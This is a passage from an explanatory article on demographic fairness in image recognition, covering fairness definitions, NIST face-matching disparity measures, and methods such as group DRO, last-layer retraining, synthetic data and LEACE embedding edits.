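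Models that detect people in pictures did better on darker skin in the FHIBE test set and on lighter skin in FACET. For one detector, the number of visible body points helped explain its errors in FHIBE. Among pictures with many visible points, there was no statistically significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that poses and hidden body parts produced much of the difference, though a smaller sample is also less likely to yield a significant result. A gap measured on one test set may partly result from differences between its photographs of each group.

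Photographs collected with consent may also be too easy for models to process. People in the FHIBE dataset tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, and many models did better on it than on web photographs. Error rates measured on FHIBE are therefore likely to be lower than those in ordinary use.

### Four definitions of fair performance

Even if a tester knew every error rate exactly, people could still disagree about which differences are unfair. Suppose a classifier decides whether to label a picture of a person "doctor". Let Y = 1 if the person is a doctor and Ŷ = 1 if the classifier gives the label. Let P_a and P_b be shares within groups a and b.

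Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the label equally often in both groups:

P_a(Ŷ = 1) = P_b(Ŷ = 1)

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so that doctors in both groups are equally likely to get the label, and so are people who are not doctors:

P_a(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = P_b(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

P_a(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = P_b(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

Equal accuracy requires an accuracy gap of zero:

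P_a(Ŷ = Y) = P_b(Ŷ = Y)

Best worst-group performance does not require equality. Among the available classifiers, it selects the one with the highest value of

min over groups g of P_g(Ŷ = Y)

Requiring equal accuracy across groups can favour a worse classifier. If one classifier is 80% accurate on both groups and another is 99% accurate on one and 85% on the other, this requirement favours the first, even though the second is more accurate for both groups. Accuracy can also hide differences in one kind of error. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) found that the true positive rate on the Racial Faces in-the-Wild dataset was 11.25% lower for Africans.

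### Why the definitions conflict

Users who search their photographs for "doctor" may care about another quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of pictures with the label that really show doctors. If the groups contain different shares of doctors, a classifier that makes false positives can't have equal PPV and equalised odds at once, unless it never finds any doctors. The reason is a relation known as Chouldechova's identity, after the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

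FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of doctors who get the label. The base rate p is the share of the group's pictures that show doctors.

The identity follows from counting false positives. Among n pictures, the classifier correctly labels TPR × p × n as showing doctors. For every correct "doctor" label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false positives is the product of these two quantities. Dividing it by the (1 − p) × n pictures that don't show doctors gives the false positive rate.

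The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Doctors labelled "doctor" | 400 | 160 |
| Others labelled "doctor" | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pictures with the label | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |

A "doctor" label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the classifier finds the same share of doctors in each. Yet it mislabels non-doctors as doctors four times as often in group A as in group B. If an engineer reduced group A's false positive rate to 0.05 and kept its true positive rate at 0.80, group A's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its "doctor" labels that are correct, would rise to 0.94. The label would then be less reliable in group B than in group A.

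A perfect classifier avoids this conflict, because with a PPV of 1 the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. But it would still violate demographic parity, since it would label 50% of group A and 20% of group B as doctors. Raising group B's share to 50% would mean mislabeling at least 300 people as doctors.

For image labelling, the conflict between equal error rates and equal positive predictive value (PPV) matters most when a label is hard to judge and much more common in one group, as with many occupations. How common a label is also depends on the collection. A classifier with the same true and false positive rates everywhere will have a different PPV in a hospital's archive than in a family's photo library, so if a developer equalises PPV across groups in one collection, it may still be unequal in the other.

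The conflict is much smaller for labels that a model gets right nearly every time. With a true positive rate and a PPV of 0.99, the false positive rates in the example would be 1% and 0.25%, a gap of 0.75 percentage points instead of 15. The conflict doesn't arise when a model labels people as gorillas, because the base rate is zero in every group. Every use of the label is a mistake, and reducing these mistakes for one group doesn't require accepting more of them for another. Equal error rates would still not be enough, because the label is a racist insult when applied to Black people in a way that it is not for white people.

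### How NIST summarises differences between groups

Face matching tests avoid the base-rate problem by measuring false matches and missed matches on separate sets of pairs. But a test with dozens of groups produces dozens of rates, so NIST condenses them into several summary measures. The simplest is the worst-to-best ratio, which is the highest false match rate of any group divided by the lowest. This ratio depends heavily on the lowest rate, which testers often must estimate from very few errors.

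Another measure divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. (The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product.) A third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. In the version that runs from 0 to 1, it is

Gini = average difference between two groups' rates / (2 × average rate)

where the average difference is over all pairs of groups and ignores its sign. A result of 0 means that all groups have the same rate, and 1 means that one group has all the errors.

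These measures can rank systems differently, as two invented systems with four groups show.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million, groups 1 to 4 | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 12 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 10 | 6 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Y scores better than X on the worst-to-best ratio but worse on the other two measures. Yet Y has far fewer false matches than X in groups 2 and 3 and only slightly more in groups 1 and 4. None of the three measures reflects the overall number of errors, so X's scores would stay the same if it made a hundred times as many false matches in every group.

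False match rates differ widely between groups, much more than missed-match rates do. In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates often varied by factors below 3. In 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the worst missed-match rate was almost always one to two times the geometric mean, while the worst false match rate was between 6 and over 300 times the mean.

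In a June talk titled *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) presented results for an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics, with the threshold set for an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs from Ghana, so the rate for Ghana was about 15 times as high. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted in NIST's latest results, even as different vendors took the lead.

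Differences between groups can be even larger when software searches a database for a face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples in which searches for people who were not in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women, and about 19 times as often for West African women, as for East European women.

Part of this difference comes from the makeup of the database, because a person has more chances of a false match when it contains more people from their own group. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within the same group, adjusting for group size reduces the factor of 200 for East Asian women to about 60 but raises the factor of 19 for West African women to about 50. The raw figures therefore make the algorithms seem to work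 much better for West African women than for East Asian women, when they may be about equally poor at telling women apart within each group.

### When measures disagree about the same system

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes two scores that combine false matches and missed matches in a single number. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses the largest difference between groups in each kind of error, and GARBE uses the Gini coefficient of each.

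The choice between differences and ratios matters a great deal when errors are rare. The Innovatrics algorithm's false match rates for Polish and Ghanaian men differ by only 0.06 percentage points, but by a factor of 15. That gap would have little effect on a score based on differences, and a gap of one percentage point in missed matches would outweigh it. The ratio is more informative for someone worried about wrongful arrest, because it shows how much more often the system will point to the wrong person in one group. The difference is more useful for estimating how many people that will affect.

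Studies from 2026 found that fairness measures disagree in practice. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied several common measures to face recognition, grouping people in several ways, and concluded that current methods of evaluating fairness are inherently unstable. It proposes an index of how inconsistent the measures are for a given model. Fime, a company that sells testing services, compared 19 measures in *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* and concluded that the right one depends on the type of bias. Reporting on that research in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) says that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

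A vendor can make its system look fairer by choosing which groups to compare, without reporting anything false. In 2022, Corsight announced that its false match rates were equal for Black and white men and for Black and white women, according to Biometric Update. In NIST's results that July, which covered more groups, the product's highest false match rate for any group was 20.6 times the geometric mean across groups.

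Testers can also make a system look fairer by choosing a separate threshold for each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports results obtained this way to allow comparison with older work, but strongly discourages the practice because the results are too optimistic. NIST says a system normally uses one threshold because it can't change the threshold to suit the person in the photograph. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, therefore recommends the same threshold for all groups. NIST describes both the Gini coefficient and the worst rate over the geometric mean as mandatory under the standard, while *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* notes that the standard does not prescribe any single score. A buyer who gets each group's error rates at that one threshold, and the number of people tested,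 can calculate any of these measures and judge which differences might be due to chance.

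## Repairing the model by changing its data or training

An engineer who has found a real accuracy gap can retrain the model and change either the images it sees or the quantity that training minimises. These methods differ most in how many group labels they need. Some need a label for every training image, while others need labels only for a few hundred images set aside for tuning.

### Making small groups count for more

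Reweighting divides the loss on each image by its group's share of the training set, which cancels the advantage large groups have in standard training. Resampling has the same aim, but the engineer instead draws each batch so that all groups appear equally often.

In the span of one ordinary pass through Waterbirds, balanced sampling uses each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds over land about 21 times, but only about a third of the pictures of landbirds over land. An engineer can also discard images until every group is as small as the smallest, but that would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

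All these versions need a group label for every training image. Another version needs only the ordinary labels, which it balances so that "blond" and "dark" come up equally often. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), even this can improve accuracy on groups that the model classifies poorly. That makes sense for blond men, who are rare in CelebA partly because blond people are rare in it.

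Balancing stops working when a model memorises its training images. Once the loss on every image is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 20 hardly changes which model is best. The model may still fail on new pictures of the small group, but those failures don't appear in the training loss.

### Group DRO

Weights based on group size are only a guess at what each group needs, because a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training instead. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed, training minimises

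max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

rather than the average loss over all images. Every group starts with the same weight q_g. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × loss on group g), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the model to lower the sum of q_g × (loss on group g).

In a hypothetical example, four groups have weights of 0.25 each, η is 0.5, and the loss is 1.1 for one group and 0.1 for each of the others. One update raises the weight of the group with the highest loss to 0.35, and five updates would raise it to 0.80 if the losses stayed the same. As the model improves on that group, the group's loss falls and its weight stops growing. These updates add less than 5% to the training time.

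At first, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with standard training, because both models had memorised practically all the training images. Group DRO needs regularisation, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training images perfectly. A common kind adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of the model's numbers. Sagawa and colleagues made this penalty 1,000 times stronger than usual for CelebA and 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Stopping the training early worked about as well.

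Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. With the same strong penalties, standard training reached only 37.8% on CelebA and 21.3% on Waterbirds. When a model can't fit every image, standard training fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

Even the regularised model was 15.4 percentage points more accurate on its 56 training pictures of waterbirds over land than on new ones, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of images and C is a constant they tuned. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so training focuses more on them. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

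The table compares the methods after a wider search for good settings.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Balanced sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Balanced sampling is much simpler and delivers most of the improvement, but it is less dependable. On a language task in the same study, it did slightly worse than standard training on the worst-performing group, while group DRO did 11 points better.

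Like balanced sampling, group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and it protects only the groups that someone has listed.

### Finding rare images by their errors

Labelling every training image by group is expensive, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't require it. An engineer trains a model in the standard way but stops early, while the model still relies heavily on the shortcut, and lists the training images it gets wrong. The engineer then trains a second, final model, using each listed image many times per pass through the data and every other image once.

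On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds over land, but they made up only 19% of it. The published figures imply that more than half of the listed images showed waterbirds over water, where the background predicts the correct label. These images also helped, since waterbirds of any kind are much rarer in the data than landbirds, and removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to work by changing the mix of groups rather than by finding particularly instructive images.

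Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training in the same study. Group DRO scored higher, at 91.4% and 88.9%.

The method needs no group labels for training, but it does need them for tuning, which means choosing when to stop the first model and how often to repeat the listed images. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, which is worse than standard training. It collapsed in the same way for two other methods that train without group labels. Fairly few labels are enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, though half as many gave only 76.0%.

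Wrong labels are a further danger because a model that has learned a label well will predict a different one for images that carry it by mistake. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of a rare group and 2,000 images with random wrong labels, and the first model's predictions differ from the labels on 900 of the rare-group images and 1,900 of the mislabeled ones. (These numbers are invented and ignore the model's other mistakes.) About two thirds of the listed images then have wrong labels, and the final model trains on them repeatedly.

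### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the encoder often doesn't have to learn anything new, although the methods so far assume it does. They took classifiers trained on Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against plain grey. A model with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the normal test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones. Another model, whose training images contained no birds over the "wrong" background, went from 38.4% to 94%. Training on grey images from the start gave 95.5%, so both encoders had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as they could have, but the classification head gave too much weight to the background.

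Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the repair that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding, keeps the encoder and replaces the head:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, then freeze the encoder and discard the head.
2. Collect a small set of new images with equal numbers from every group, and compute their embeddings.
3. Fit a new head to these embeddings.

The last step is ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). DFR counts as a post-hoc patch, even though it involves some training, because the encoder doesn't change. It needs group labels only for the small balanced set. The images in that set should not come from the training data, because reusing training images gave clearly worse results. This is probably because the encoder has partly memorised them, so the head can't learn from their embeddings which features will work on new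 images. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) avoids the problem by training the encoder on one part of the training data and the head on the other.

DFR can't recover a feature that the encoder never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images whose top half was a simple handwritten digit and whose bottom half, which determined the label, was harder to classify. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new head could recover the harder feature from the embeddings with high accuracy. When it matched in all of them, a new head could still recover the harder feature if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a photograph of a car or truck.

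An encoder may also learn a feature but lose it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the new head to features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Penalising differences between groups

A more direct approach puts the unwanted difference into the formula that training minimises:

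average loss + λ × |difference between the groups|

The difference between groups can be in how often each one gets a label or in how often the model errs on it, depending on which definition of fairness the engineer chose. The constant λ sets how much average accuracy the engineer will give up to reduce this difference. Gap Regularization (GapReg) is a well-known method of this kind. Adversarial methods such as LAFTR pursue a similar goal by training a second, smaller network to guess a person's group from the embedding, and adjusting the encoder so that the guesses fail.

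Error-rate penalties and adversarial training both need group labels for the training images. An error-rate penalty has the same weakness as reweighting, since a model that has memorised its training images makes no errors on either group during training, so the penalty is zero. Adversarial training can also remove useful information. If a sign of disease looks different on dark skin, removing all information about skin tone from the embedding may make that sign harder to detect.

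### Altered and synthetic images

Data augmentation creates variants of existing pictures. RandAugment, a widely used version, needs no group labels. It picks a few changes at random for each training image, such as rotating it, shifting it or making it brighter, and keeps the label. This makes memorising harder, because the model rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Mixup overlays two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, for example 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". An engineer with group labels can choose to blend images from different groups.

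Augmentation can't supply a missing combination of attributes, because a rotated picture of a dark-haired man still shows a dark-haired man. Some changes also destroy what the label refers to. In training images for a skin disease model, for instance, random colour changes can remove signs of the disease.

Image generators can produce the missing combinations, but they have also learned shortcuts. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, often put water in the background when they asked for a waterbird on land. So they trained the generator further on real pictures from each group. In the most elaborate version, they sorted each group's pictures into clusters of similar images and trained a separate generator for each cluster. They produced 5,000 pictures per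 group, used CLIP to select the best 75%, and trained a classifier on those alone. Finally, they froze its encoder and fitted a new head to the real images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the usual datasets and on extreme versions in which 99.9% of the training images fit the shortcut. UTKFace is a collection of faces labeled by sex, in which the researchers made men and girls rare.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Synthetic images |
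|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 84.1% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Waterbirds, extreme | 29.0% | 23.5% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, extreme | 31.7% | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| UTKFace, extreme | 31.0% | 30.5% | 60.5% |

Synthetic images are worth the effort mainly when a group has very few real images. Group DRO then has too few images to give more weight to, while a generator trained on images of blond women can still produce passable images of blond men.

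The UTKFace results show that synthetic images can lower worst-group accuracy. With one generator per group instead of one per cluster, worst-group accuracy on the usual version was 57.9%, well below standard training, and the synthetic images of girls covered only a narrow range of ages and backgrounds. On the extreme version, the generator without further training did better (67.8%) than the more elaborate method, which produced many irrelevant pictures.

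Basu and colleagues also tried mixing real and synthetic pictures in a single round of training, which lowered accuracy. They suspect this happened because the two kinds look too different. If nearly all the blond men in a training set are synthetic, for example, traces left by the generator become a new shortcut for "blond".

### A benchmark with careful tuning

Each of these studies comes from researchers with a method to promote, and most of the studies use the same few datasets. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents the most thorough independent comparison, a benchmark called NH-Fair ("NH" stands for "no harm"). It compares standard training with 13 alternatives on seven datasets. The alternatives include most of the methods above, but not Just Train Twice or synthetic images.

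The comparison is valuable mainly because every method got the same chance to do well. Tan and colleagues searched through 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, then averaged five runs. This took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. Earlier papers had often kept settings such as the learning rate the same for all methods, which can make a new method look good merely because the settings suit it.

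Tan and colleagues also used group labels to select the baseline from the models with standard training. They chose the model whose accuracies on the two groups came closest to the best seen for each. For the other methods, they preferred models that beat this baseline on both groups. Selecting the baseline this way made little difference on most datasets, but it raised the worst-group score on HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset, from 83.6 to 84.7.

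The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, or AUC times 100 for the two medical datasets. There are two groups in every case.

| Dataset, label and groups | Standard training | RandAugment | Balanced sampling | Group DRO | DFR | GapReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, by sex | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| UTKFace: sex, by race | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
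| FairFace: race, by sex | 66.3 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| FACET: visible face, by gender | 64.3 | 64.9 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| HAM10000: malignant, by age | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: malignant, by skin type | 88.4 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Waterbirds: kind of bird, by background | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 85.7 |

Most methods did not reliably beat well-tuned standard training. Of the 13 methods, six had the best worst-group score on at least one dataset, and none stood out on every dataset. Many differences between methods were also within the variation between runs. On FACET, for example, LAFTR had the highest average score, 68.6%, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 8.6 points.

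RandAugment was the most consistent method. It raised average performance on all seven datasets and worst-group performance on six, with almost no change on the seventh. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes, which could have altered skin tone. The gains were modest, at most 1.8 points for the worst group, and they did not narrow the gaps between groups. On five datasets the gap grew slightly because the better-served group gained more. RandAugment is best seen as an easy way to improve a model for nearly everyone.

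Some of RandAugment's advantage might also come from ordinary tuning. In the main comparison, Tan and colleagues chose between two optimisers (rules for adjusting the model based on the measured loss). In a separate test, they tried two more with standard training. With one of them, AdamW, standard training's worst-group score on Fitzpatrick17k rose to 90.5, slightly above RandAugment's 90.2. The choice of optimiser mattered more than batch size or model size on most datasets and measures.

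The results also show how easily an engineer can overestimate a repair. On the validation images, which Tan and colleagues used to choose between models, DFR beat standard training for both groups on all seven datasets. On the test images, it did so on only two. DFR fits its new head to held-out images, so if those were the validation images, its validation scores would be too good. RandAugment is the only method they recorded as improving results for both groups on all seven datasets, on both the validation and test images.

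### Why success on Waterbirds did not carry over

DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost five points, but on the six datasets of people it raised it by at most 0.2 points and usually lowered it. Several other methods also did better on Waterbirds than elsewhere. Tan and colleagues conclude that a shortcut such as a background may be easier to remove than the subtler differences between groups of people, and they recommend caution in using Waterbirds to test fairness.

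This fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found about the encoder. The bird and the background are separate things in the picture, and the encoder learns both, so a new head only has to weight them differently. If an encoder has never learned to distinguish lesions on dark skin, a new head has nothing to reweight. Some of the datasets also had little to repair. On FairFace, the gap between men and women was only 0.9 points with standard training, so a method designed to close gaps could hardly help.

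NH-Fair's Waterbirds figures are not comparable with those from earlier papers because NH-Fair groups the pictures by background alone, which mixes waterbirds and landbirds in each group. Sagawa and colleagues used four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Waterbirds make up about 22% of the test images over either background. If a model were right about 99% of landbirds over land but only 60% of waterbirds over land, its accuracy on the combined group would be about 90%, which would hide most of the failure on waterbirds.

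It still showed in another of NH-Fair's measures. With standard training, overall accuracy differed between the two backgrounds by 2.9 points, but accuracy for a given kind of bird differed by an average of 33 points. DFR reduced the second figure to 2, while group DRO left it at 33. Group DRO's failure here, after its earlier success, would make sense if it too received only the two backgrounds as groups. The losses on waterbirds over land would then be hidden by averaging them with those on the much more numerous landbirds. The CelebA results also need to be compared with care, since NH-Fair used wavy hair as the label and the earlier papers used blond hair.

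### Larger vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested 12 open vision-language models, with 4 to 109 billion parameters, that answer questions about pictures. These models had no training on the benchmark's own labels. The table shows averages over the five non-medical datasets, from the smallest to the largest model in each family. (The last Llama model belongs to a newer generation than the other two.)

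| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Accuracy gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 68%, 70%, 71% | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32, 72 | 77%, 73%, 78% | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 67%, 73%, 76% | 10.5, 2.1, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | 11, 90, 109 | 75%, 76%, 79% | 10.1, 11.1, 5.1 |

Larger models were usually more accurate, but not reliably fairer. Switching model families changed the gap more than switching to a larger model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

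The results were mixed compared with those of small classifiers trained for the task. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters reached 91% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, above every specialised method, probably because it never trained on that dataset's skewed backgrounds. On CelebA it reached only 66%, compared with 84% for standard training. Part of that difference may come from different definitions of wavy hair. CLIP had a 16-point gap between men and women on the same task, and two methods for removing bias from its embeddings reduced this only to 15.6 and 13.7 points.

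The wording of the question can matter more than any of these repairs. Tan and colleagues asked about wavy hair in three ways and found broadly consistent results for most models. But the gap for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was 1.8, 3.9 or 23.6 points, depending on the wording. When they asked for open-ended descriptions of people's ethnic background, the two Llama 3.2 models refused 81% and 95% of the time, which left too few answers to measure a gap.

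### When a gap closes because one group loses

A performance gap between two groups can shrink because the model gets better for the worse-served group or because it gets worse for the better-served one. The second case is called levelling down, and it benefits no one.

Penalties on group differences invite it. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, and λ is 1. The quantity to minimise is the average loss of 0.35 plus the difference of 0.3, or 0.65. If the model gets worse for the first group, so that its loss rises to 0.4, the average becomes 0.45 and the difference 0.1, for a total of 0.55. Training counts this as progress although nobody is better off. (The numbers are illustrative.)

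GapReg had a similar effect on CelebA. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.76 to 5.90 percentage points because the better-served group lost more accuracy than the other group. Its accuracy fell from about 90.5% to 89.1%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 83.76% to 83.17%. These changes are small, and the gap varied by almost a point between runs. But on the test images, GapReg and group DRO each did worse than standard training for both groups on five of the seven datasets.

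The accuracy gap between groups can shrink just because the model got worse for one of them, so a claim that a repair has made a model fairer should include each group's accuracy before and after. Tan and colleagues would also require that no group does worse than under standard training. They argue that in medicine, giving up accuracy for the sake of equality conflicts with the duties to benefit patients and to avoid harming them. It is hard to disagree when the repair only lowers accuracy for the better-served group, since missing more cancers on light skin doesn't help patients with dark skin.

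As a general rule, though, the requirement is too strict, because it entitles the better-served group to all of its current accuracy, some of which may come from a shortcut. A classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water will lose some correct answers when it stops doing so, but those answers didn't show that it could recognise the birds.

Other losses come with a gain for another group. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. Among 100,000 such photographs, about 850 show blond men. Group DRO would make at least 350 fewer mistakes on those and at least 2,350 more on the rest, so standard training makes fewer mistakes in total. The case for group DRO is that no group has an error rate above about 11%, whereas standard training gets more than half of the blond men wrong.

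Even GapReg's result on CelebA has some merit. Among people with the same type of hair, accuracy differed between men and women by 18 points on average with standard training and by only 6 with GapReg. If the label decides whose pictures turn up in a search, such a difference puts one sex at a disadvantage, and cutting it by two thirds may well justify losing one point of overall accuracy. That loss would be much harder to justify in medical diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient does not disadvantage another.

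## Correcting the features of a model without retraining it

Many developers can't retrain their encoder. Someone who downloads CLIP gets a finished encoder without its training data. A company that owns its encoder may prefer not to change it, because one encoder can serve many features of a product, as in Apple's Photos app, and a change that fixes one feature could make others worse. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings instead of images, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), so the recipients have no images to train on.

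Developers who don't retrain a model can still edit its embeddings before they reach the classification head. This changes the features themselves, whereas last-layer retraining changes how the head weights them. The aim is usually to remove information about a group or a shortcut. If an embedding contains no information about a person's sex, the head can't treat sex as evidence for "nurse".

### From adversarial training to projection

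The idea of deleting group information began with adversarial removal, the method behind LAFTR, in which a second network (the adversary) tries to guess the group from the embedding. Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

loss on the label − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets how much the adversary's failures count. Adversarial removal requires control over the encoder's training, and its success is hard to verify. If the adversary fails, a larger network, or one that trains for longer on the finished embeddings, may still succeed.

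Linear projection leaves the encoder as it is. The developer looks for a direction u in the space of embeddings along which the groups differ, for example by subtracting the average embedding of men from that of women, and scales it to length 1. Every embedding x is then replaced by

x' = x − (x·u)u

The dot product x·u measures how far x extends along u, and the formula subtracts that amount of u from x. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers, x = (5, 0), and the direction were u = (0.6, 0.8), then x·u would be 3 and x' would be (5 − 1.8, 0 − 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), which has a dot product of zero with u. With CLIP, a developer can find u without any pictures by subtracting the text embedding of "a photo of a man" from that of "a photo of a woman".

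One projection may leave much of the information about the group in the features if the direction u is badly chosen. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, projects out the direction of the classifier's weights, and trains another classifier on what remains, continuing until the classifiers can no longer predict the group. Each round also removes any other information that lay along the same direction.

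Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, measured this damage on BERT, a language model. They tried to remove information about a word's part of speech, which had 18 categories. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their method, also called LEACE, deleted 17 dimensions.

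A third method, RLACE, combines projection with adversarial removal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as training a linear predictor of the attribute against a linear edit that may remove only a limited number of directions. In Belrose and colleagues' experiments, RLACE removed the attribute almost completely, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster because it computes its edit from a formula.

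### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE rests on an exact result. No linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. ("Better" here means a lower loss, for any of the convex losses that engineers normally use to train linear classifiers.)

A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average embedding. So if two groups have the same average embedding, every linear score has the same average in both, and no choice of weights achieves a lower loss than giving everyone the same score.

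LEACE equalises the averages in three steps:

1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Project out the directions that are correlated with the group.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For two groups, the second step removes a single direction. Plain projection along the difference between the two averages would also equalise them, but LEACE changes the embeddings as little as possible on average, which preserves more of the other information.

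The guarantee covers linear classifiers on the data that the developer used to fit LEACE. He and colleagues also tested LEACE beyond those conditions, using face photographs from CelebA, four encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the label and the other was the information to remove. On the fitting data, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the removed attribute, as the guarantee requires. On new photographs, it reached 0.54 to 0.55. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

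A developer who checks the edited embeddings only with a linear classifier could report complete success even though they still contain nearly all the information the edit was meant to remove.

### An attribute spread over the whole picture

An attribute such as race or sex is harder to remove from a model because it isn't confined to one feature. Evidence for this comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The chest X-ray models also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

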